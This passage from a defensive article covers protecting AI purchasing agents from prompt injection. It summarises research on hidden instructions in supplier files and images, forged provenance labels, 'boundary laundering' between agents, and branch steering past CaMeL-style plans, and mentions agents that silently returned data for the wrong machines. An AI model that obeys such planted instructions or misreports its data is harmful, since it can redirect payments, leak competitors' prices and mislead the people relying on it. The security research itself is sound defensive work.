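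### A safe way to fetch files

The manufacturer should download linked files such as `prices.xlsx` with a separate program, the fetcher, in a sandbox that holds none of the agent's credentials. The fetcher can protect the internal network from server-side request forgery by following these steps:

1. Take the link from the `url` field of the supplier's message. If the model wrote the address, a hidden instruction could make it include company data.
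2. Accept only addresses that begin with `https`. Other schemes could make the fetcher read files from its own disk.
3. Split the address into its components once, and reject malformed names. Otherwise the check and the connection might use different names, as happened in Claude Code.
4. Look up the name and reject it if any result points to the internal network, the fetcher's own machine or a cloud metadata service. This stops a public-looking name from leading to an internal server.
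5. Connect to the numeric address that passed the check, while verifying the server's certificate against the original name. A second lookup could return a different address, which was the flaw in Docling's check.
6. Treat every redirect as a new link, repeat the process from step 2, and give up after a few redirects. Otherwise an approved server could redirect the fetcher to an internal one.
7. Count the bytes as they arrive, and stop at a fixed size or time. A server can declare a false size or keep the connection open indefinitely.
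8. Save the file in quarantine under a random name, and tell the supplier only whether the download succeeded. Detailed error messages could reveal which internal addresses exist.

A firewall should also block the fetcher from reaching internal addresses, in case one of these steps contains a mistake. BeyondTrust mentions earlier research in which credentials were stolen from AgentCore through its metadata service, so the danger exists even inside a Firecracker virtual machine.

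### Attacks on four agents

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to an untrusted user of a shared computer and the surrounding software to the kernel. If someone tricks one user, an operating system should still protect the others, and the paper argues that an agent's software should do the same when someone tricks the model.

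They tested four open-source agents: OpenClaw; IronClaw, a security-focused version; Nanobot, a much smaller program; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's package for running OpenClaw inside a sandbox. Each of the 16 attacks came from a malicious skill or from a person whom the agent already allowed to send messages. The researchers watched for the effects at the level of the operating system, so they didn't have to rely on what the agent said it had done. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table gives the number of successes out of the attacks that applied to each agent:

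| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Host files, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
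| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

All four agents revealed one user's secret to another user and sent unauthorised messages to a third person. Only NemoClaw blocked requests to arbitrary web addresses.

Sandboxes protected the host fairly well. With its sandbox enabled, Nanobot stopped all five attacks on host files, settings and secrets, but the sandbox is off by default. NemoClaw stopped four of the five, but nothing inside its sandbox kept users and skills apart.

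A purchasing agent could have the same problem with suppliers. If it negotiates with ten of them in a shared workspace, any one might ask for the others' prices. Pirch and colleagues suggest separate session records and a separate workspace for each person the agent deals with, and the manufacturer could do this for each supplier.

The main tests used Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model. With GPT-5.5, successful attacks fell from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw, but only from 7 to 6 on IronClaw. The researchers conclude that the choice of model made little difference to many of the attacks, which fits the IronClaw results better than the OpenClaw results. However, they did not rewrite the failed OpenClaw attacks for GPT-5.5, as a determined attacker would.

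### Actions the agent is allowed to take

Even perfect isolation would not stop the purchasing agent from acting on the sentence about new bank details. The purchasing system is an approved destination, and changing supplier records is part of the agent's job, so no sandbox or proxy rule would block the change.

Zhong and colleagues found the same limit to sandboxing in 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the cases with confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% affected something outside the project folder, where a strict sandbox might have helped. In the rest, the damage was to files the agent needed for its work.

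Their own file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. The manufacturer could likewise let the purchasing agent propose a new bank account, but have the system hold the change until an employee has phoned the supplier. The call has to come before any money leaves the bank, because holding a change works only while the manufacturer still controls the result.

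## How can a model use an untrusted file without obeying it?

For the purchasing agent to use the prices in `prices.xlsx`, some model has to read the file's text, including the sentence about new bank details. Developers can train or tell the model to ignore instructions in files. They can also build the agent so that the model can do little harm if it follows one.

### Marking text as data and ranking instructions

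The simplest measure is to put markers around a file's text and tell the model that everything between them is data. Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) propose a standard set of tags for this in *A2AS*. They object that stricter designs add delay and cost and force developers to restructure their applications. But tags work only if the model treats the tagged text as data. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks on one marking method succeeded about 1% of the time in a fixed test and more than 95% of the time once the attacker adapted.

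Marking also gives little protection when the user asks the agent to use what the file contains. In *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) gave a model a stored note from an attacker's email, wrapped in OpenClaw's markers and security warning. The note described a daily health check and included the attacker's web address. When the owner asked for "that daily health-check we got the email about", the model scheduled a job that reported to the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials.

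Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source. In OpenAI's ranking, system messages come first, then the developer's, then the user's, and finally tool results, including files. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking with sets of replies. B₀ contains every possible reply, and Cᵢ contains the replies that satisfy the instructions of source *i*, counting from the highest rank:

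Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Under this rule, the model ignores a lower instruction only if it conflicts with a higher one. If the manufacturer's system prompt forbids changes to bank details, the model ignores the supplier's sentence. If the prompt never mentions bank details, there may be no conflict, and the rule alone gives the model no reason to refuse.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts of this kind while another model kept rewriting the attacks. Before training, the model followed the ranking 84.1% of the time, averaged over 16 tests; afterward, it did so 94.1% of the time. Against people who adapted their attacks, the rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Training removed about two-thirds of the failures but did not eliminate them.

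Training can fail in several ways. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) notes that a model may overlook an instruction, rank it wrongly, or reason correctly but still write a reply that breaks the ranking. Forwarding adds a problem that training can't fix, because the supplier's words reach the finance agent under A2A's `user` role, and the agent's software may therefore rank them above an ordinary tool result.

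### A reader without tools

A stronger approach is to use separate models for reading the file and for acting. The software developer Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. A quarantined model with no tools reads the file, while a privileged model, which never receives the file's text, plans the work and can call tools.

The quarantined model should return typed fields, such as a price as a number, a delivery date as a date and a currency from a fixed list. Ordinary code rejects anything else. A price between €0.01 and €100.00 has 10,000 possible values, so the field can carry at most

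log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits

which is less than two ordinary characters of text. An attacker who controls the quarantined model can choose a false price but can't fit an instruction into the field. A "comments" field of 200 characters would have plenty of room for one, so no model with tools should read it.

The planner also has to fix the steps before anything reads the file. If it waited for the price and then decided what to do, the file would have some influence over which tools it called. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has the planner write a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the manufacturer's quote, with a contract price of €1.40, the program might be:

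```
file     = read_file("quote.pdf")
price    = extract(file, "unit price in euros", number)
delivery = extract(file, "delivery date", date)
if price <= 1.40:
    place_order(supplier=1041, quantity=2000,
                price=price, delivery=delivery)
else:
    tell_buyer(price)
```

The planner has seen only the buyer's request and descriptions of the tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the quarantined model for each `extract` line. It also tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the tags as a record of a value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, small policy functions check the tags and allow or refuse the call.

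Several attacks in the quote would now fail, at different steps:

| Attack | What happens | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| White text asks the agent to send the supplier its competitors' quotes | The planner never reads the request, and the program has no step that opens other quotes | The fixed plan |
| Hidden text tells the quarantined model to change the supplier's bank account | The model has no tool for changing records | The quarantine |
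| Hidden text makes the quarantined model return an instruction instead of a price | The interpreter accepts only a number | The type check |
| The buyer asks the agent to update the supplier's details from the file, which contains a thief's account number | The program includes the change, but the number's tag shows that it came from the file | The policy check, if a policy covers account numbers |
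| The PDF's hidden text layer gives €1.39, while the visible page shows €1.60 | The number is valid, so the agent places the order | Nowhere |

In the last case, the attacker uses a false value to choose between two steps that were already in the program. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead such an agent to click through to a malicious site while following its plan, which included dismissing cookie notices.

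### How much work CaMeL still gets done

AgentDojo, the simulated office environment, has a banking suite with 16 tasks and nine attacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on it with its policies on and off, and compared it with their own agent, RANDORI. They attempted each task three times without an attack, giving 48 runs per row. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ:

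| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 (75%) | 2 of 432 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 (65%) | 0 of 432 |

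Separating the planner from the data accounted for most of the protection, since only five of 622 attacks succeeded with the policies off. Turning the policies on stopped those five too, but completed tasks fell from 66 of 96 to 36. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack was easy for this design to stop because it needed an action that would never appear in a program for the user's task. AgentDojo is also older than CaMeL, so its attacks were not made for agents that plan in advance. With only 16 tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by roughly 19 to 27 percentage points either way.

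In two of the five successful attacks, the planner's own code undid the separation. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planner wrote a loop that looked up each instruction and called the matching tool. Whoever wrote the file could therefore choose any tool the loop could call.

RANDORI keeps its policies on but lets the planner declare in advance that it will trust certain data from a file. It also rehearses the program in an artificial environment, where it can correct mistakes without being exposed to real files. Two attacks on it succeeded, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to make a payment as described in a text file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Without the advance declarations, RANDORI blocked this attack but completed only 54% of the tasks when run with MiMo-v2.5.

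Garby and colleagues argue that no design of this kind can solve the payment case. The user told the agent to pay whoever the file names, so the agent can only follow the file or refuse the job. CaMeL's developers had excluded the same case from the attacks they meant to stop.

Fixed plans work less well when the agent can't predict what it will find. For screen-based work, Foerster and colleagues needed plans averaging about 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that any one run never used. Even with these fallbacks, their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models without this protection. A purchasing agent that receives quotes in a known format has a much more predictable task, and could probably use a similar program for most of them.

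### Leaks in the tracking

CaMeL's protection also depends on the interpreter tagging every value correctly. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the result became trusted. A program that builds a message to the finance agent from a supplier's comment could lose the comment's untrusted tag this way.

A subtler leak comes from steps a program skips. Suppose a program sets two variables, *a* and *b*, to true. If a competitor's price is below €1.38, it sets *a* to false. If *a* is still true, it sets *b* to false. It then sends the supplier a harmless-looking message if *b* is true.

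When the competitor's price is below €1.38, the program skips the step that changes *b*. CaMeL tags a variable only when the program changes it, so *b* has no tag and the message goes out. The supplier can tell from the message that a competitor is cheaper. An attacker can't insert these lines through a file, because the planner writes the program first, but it might write something similar by accident.

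The third leak involves retries. CaMeL runs a failed program again, and the loop that does this is outside the tracking. If a policy's refusal depends on a secret, each attempt reveals the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten answers are enough to identify one price among

2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities

or any price from €0.01 to €10.24. To rule out leaks like these, Garby and colleagues wrote RANDORI in a small language whose interpreter they checked with a proof assistant. The proofs cover flows within the language, but a planner that trusts the wrong file can still cause harm.

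### When one protected agent calls another

Protecting each agent separately is not enough if one agent's data becomes another's instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague named Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicants' records, an orchestrator prepared the summary, and a notification agent sent it.

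The records contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the records as data, so the instruction did not change their programs. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole message as the user's request. The planner wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and then emailed it to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The manufacturer would have the same problem if its purchasing agent put the supplier's comments into a request to the finance agent.

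Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives every call between agents two channels. One carries the instruction, which may not depend on anything a tool returned. The other carries values, with their tags, and the receiving planner sees only the names of those values. They tested it by dividing AgentDojo's tools among several agents, with 949 attacked cases for each of five models:

| Protection | Average attack success rate |
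|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Only about nine attacks got past the separate CaMeL agents, all against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so this test can't show how much a strong model gains from the design. The researchers warn against treating that result as immunity, because attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model in larger tests.

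On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, those losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Planners that plan ahead better seem to lose less, though these tests ran without policies, which caused the largest losses in the banking suite.

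Multi-CaMeL works for a tree of agents in which each has one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open how to extend it to agents that deal with one another as equals, as a manufacturer's agent and a supplier's agent do over A2A. A2A has separate `text` and `data` parts that could hold the two channels, but it does not require the receiver to keep `data` away from its planner.

### Provenance labels and gates

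CaMeL's tags are a form of provenance label, and an agent can use such labels without a fixed plan. Let L(*x*) be the set of sources that contributed to *x*. When a program or model produces something new from several inputs, the result takes every label they had:

L(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) = L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ)

A summary of the manufacturer's contract and the supplier's quote therefore has the labels {manufacturer, supplier}. Rewording the summary, translating it or passing it through another model doesn't remove either label.

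A gate is ordinary code that checks these labels before a sensitive action. If *T* is the set of trusted sources, the gate allows an action *a* only if

L(a) ⊆ T, or the owner has approved exactly this action

With *T* = {manufacturer}, the summary could not lead to a change of bank account without approval, however convincing its wording.

Maloyan and Namiot designed such a gate in May 2026. It computes a digest of the action's type, inputs, details and target, and an approval applies only to that digest. Changing one digit of an account number would invalidate the approval. Each approval expires, works only once, and comes from a separate device that the model can't send messages through.

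The paper proves that the gate blocks every unapproved action with an untrusted source, provided that seven assumptions hold. One assumption is that the gate's software handles every read and write, but the prototype so far covers five of the ten places where it would have to. The code passes its 42 tests, but the paper does not yet measure how well the gate stops attacks or how much ordinary work it blocks.

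The gate might block a lot because it treats everything in the model's context as a possible influence on the next action. Once the purchasing agent has read one quote, every sensitive action in that session is treated as influenced by the supplier and needs approval. CaMeL can be more selective because its planner never reads the quote, so only the values taken from the file carry the supplier's label.

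In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) describe a gate they built and tested for images that carry hidden instructions. An attacker hides an instruction in the pixels or metadata of a company logo in an email signature. The instruction becomes readable only when one of the agent's tools decodes the image, so the gate, which handles all traffic between agents and tools, adds an "untrusted" label at that moment. It also keeps its own record of what entered each agent's context and blocks sensitive calls that depend on a decoded source.

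The test used 24 attacks, combining three hiding places with eight ways of disguising the wording. All 24 succeeded without a defence, 15 succeeded against each of two text scanners, and none succeeded against the labels. The gate is designed to ignore wording, so this last result mainly confirms that the software applies its rule correctly. Unsigned labels also blocked all 24 attacks in this test.

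The researchers simulated a compromised agent. Without signatures, the agent could forge a "trusted" label that a verifier in another system would accept. Without the independent record, it could attach a genuine "trusted" label from an unrelated file. The full design blocked both attacks. It failed when the researchers left a decoding tool off the list, because that tool's output got no warning label.

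The gate also blocked one of three legitimate tasks, an authorised payment that used an invoice number read from an image. The researchers added a logged step in which a person or a policy can mark a specific value as trusted, and all three tasks then succeeded. Three tasks are too few to predict how often a real company would need this step.

### Labels from another company

A label can reach another company's agent intact if the sender signs it together with the data. Yocam and colleagues use the same secret key to sign labels and to check them. Two companies should use public-key signatures instead, because with a shared key the company that checks labels could also forge them. A2A has no standard field for labels, but a sender could put them in a part's `metadata`.

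An intact label may still be false. A hostile supplier can label its own spreadsheet "trusted" and sign it, and an honest one may use software that loses labels. The manufacturer can avoid depending on the supplier's honesty by adding the supplier to whatever labels arrive:

L(received file) = {supplier} ∪ L(as declared by the supplier)

The declared labels can then make the manufacturer's gate stricter but never more lenient. If the supplier reports that part of a price list came from a steelmaker the manufacturer distrusts, the gate can block it. If the supplier leaves this out, the file still counts as the supplier's and gets no extra trust.

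Labels are also easy to lose inside one company. If an agent reads a decoded instruction and repeats it in its own words through a channel the software does not monitor, the next agent receives unlabelled text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found few that reported protecting the records against tampering. It also distinguishes a source that influenced a decision from one that supports it. Provenance labels record influence, so they can show that an account number came from the supplier's file but not whether the account belongs to the supplier.

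### Limiting what one session can combine

A company can reduce the danger by limiting what an agent can do in one session, which doesn't require tracking any data. In 2025 Willison called the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find a secret and send it out, and removing any one of the three prevents that theft.

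Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published that October, is broader because it covers changing records as well as communicating. It limits an unsupervised agent to two of three powers: processing untrusted input, reaching sensitive data or systems, and changing things or communicating outside. Maloyan and Namiot apply a variant to each of an agent's skills, requiring the owner's approval before a skill combines all three.

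The purchasing agent reads suppliers' files, sees competing quotes and writes to suppliers, so it breaks both rules. The manufacturer could divide the job among three sessions:

| Session | What it gets from the supplier | Sees competing quotes | Can write to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | The whole file | No | No |
| Comparer | Typed fields | Yes | No |
| Writer | Typed fields | No | Yes, using an order form |

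The division works only if little can pass between the sessions. If the reader gave the comparer a written summary, the summary could include the supplier's instruction. The comparer should give the writer only the chosen supplier, item and quantity, because a free-text explanation could mention a competitor's price. The separation can also fail if the reader can write to a memory file that the writer later loads.

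Counting an agent's powers is a crude measure of risk. An agent that reads suppliers' files and edits supplier records, but sees nothing confidential, satisfies the Rule of Two and could still save a thief's account number in a supplier's record. An agent with all three powers may be fairly safe if its only outgoing message is an order form with four typed fields. The rules are most useful as a quick check on a new design, especially for a company that has no provenance labels.

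### Asking a person

Gates, exceptions and the Rule of Two all tend to leave the difficult cases to a person, and people are a weak check when they get too many requests. Users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests, which suggests that they get little practice at refusing, though not necessarily that they were careless, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Reviewers can also miss a malicious step in plain view, as all 15 did in the ReadSecBench study.

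The number of requests depends mostly on where the manufacturer puts the gate. Suppose each of its 50,000 monthly files leads to one approval that takes a minute:

50,000 × 1 minute ≈ 833 hours a month

That would take about five full-time employees, and almost all the requests they saw would be harmless. If the gate covers only bank account changes, and there are 40 a month, making a ten-minute phone call for each would take less than seven hours a month in total.

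The person also needs to see the action itself. The supplier's file may have influenced the purchasing agent's explanation of the change, so the approval screen should take the old and new account numbers straight from the pending request and name the file and sheet that the new number came from. Maloyan and Namiot expect some attacks to rely on actions that look harmless on the approval screen, and think people will make more mistakes when the details are long. They plan to measure this.

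A clear screen doesn't replace the phone call, because it can't show who owns the account.

### Free text and false values

Typed fields suit prices and dates, but many files are useful because of their prose. If a manager asks for a summary of a 60-page supply contract, the quarantined model has to write sentences, and a hidden instruction could make it leave out a penalty clause. The design still prevents the summary from triggering a tool call, but the manager may rely on the summary and sign the contract. Yocam and colleagues acknowledge that their gate protects actions but not summaries, and they have not measured how often an attack would distort a summary.

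The manufacturer can limit the damage by having the quarantined model return page and clause numbers for each point, so ordinary code can show the original wording beside the summary. This makes an invented clause easy to notice, but it doesn't reveal a clause the summary omits, so someone still has to read an important contract in full.

False values can also cause trouble without an attack. In the maintenance tests, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for similar ones. The requesting agent was following a fixed program and carried on with the wrong figures. An agent without a fixed program might have noticed the error and asked again.

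A planner can guard against some of these errors by writing comparisons into the program before anyone opens the file. For example, the buyer can ask the agent to pay an invoice only if the account matches the one on record for the supplier, the price matches the contract and the warehouse has recorded the delivery. The program then checks the values in the supplier's file against the manufacturer's own records, which determine whether the payment goes ahead.
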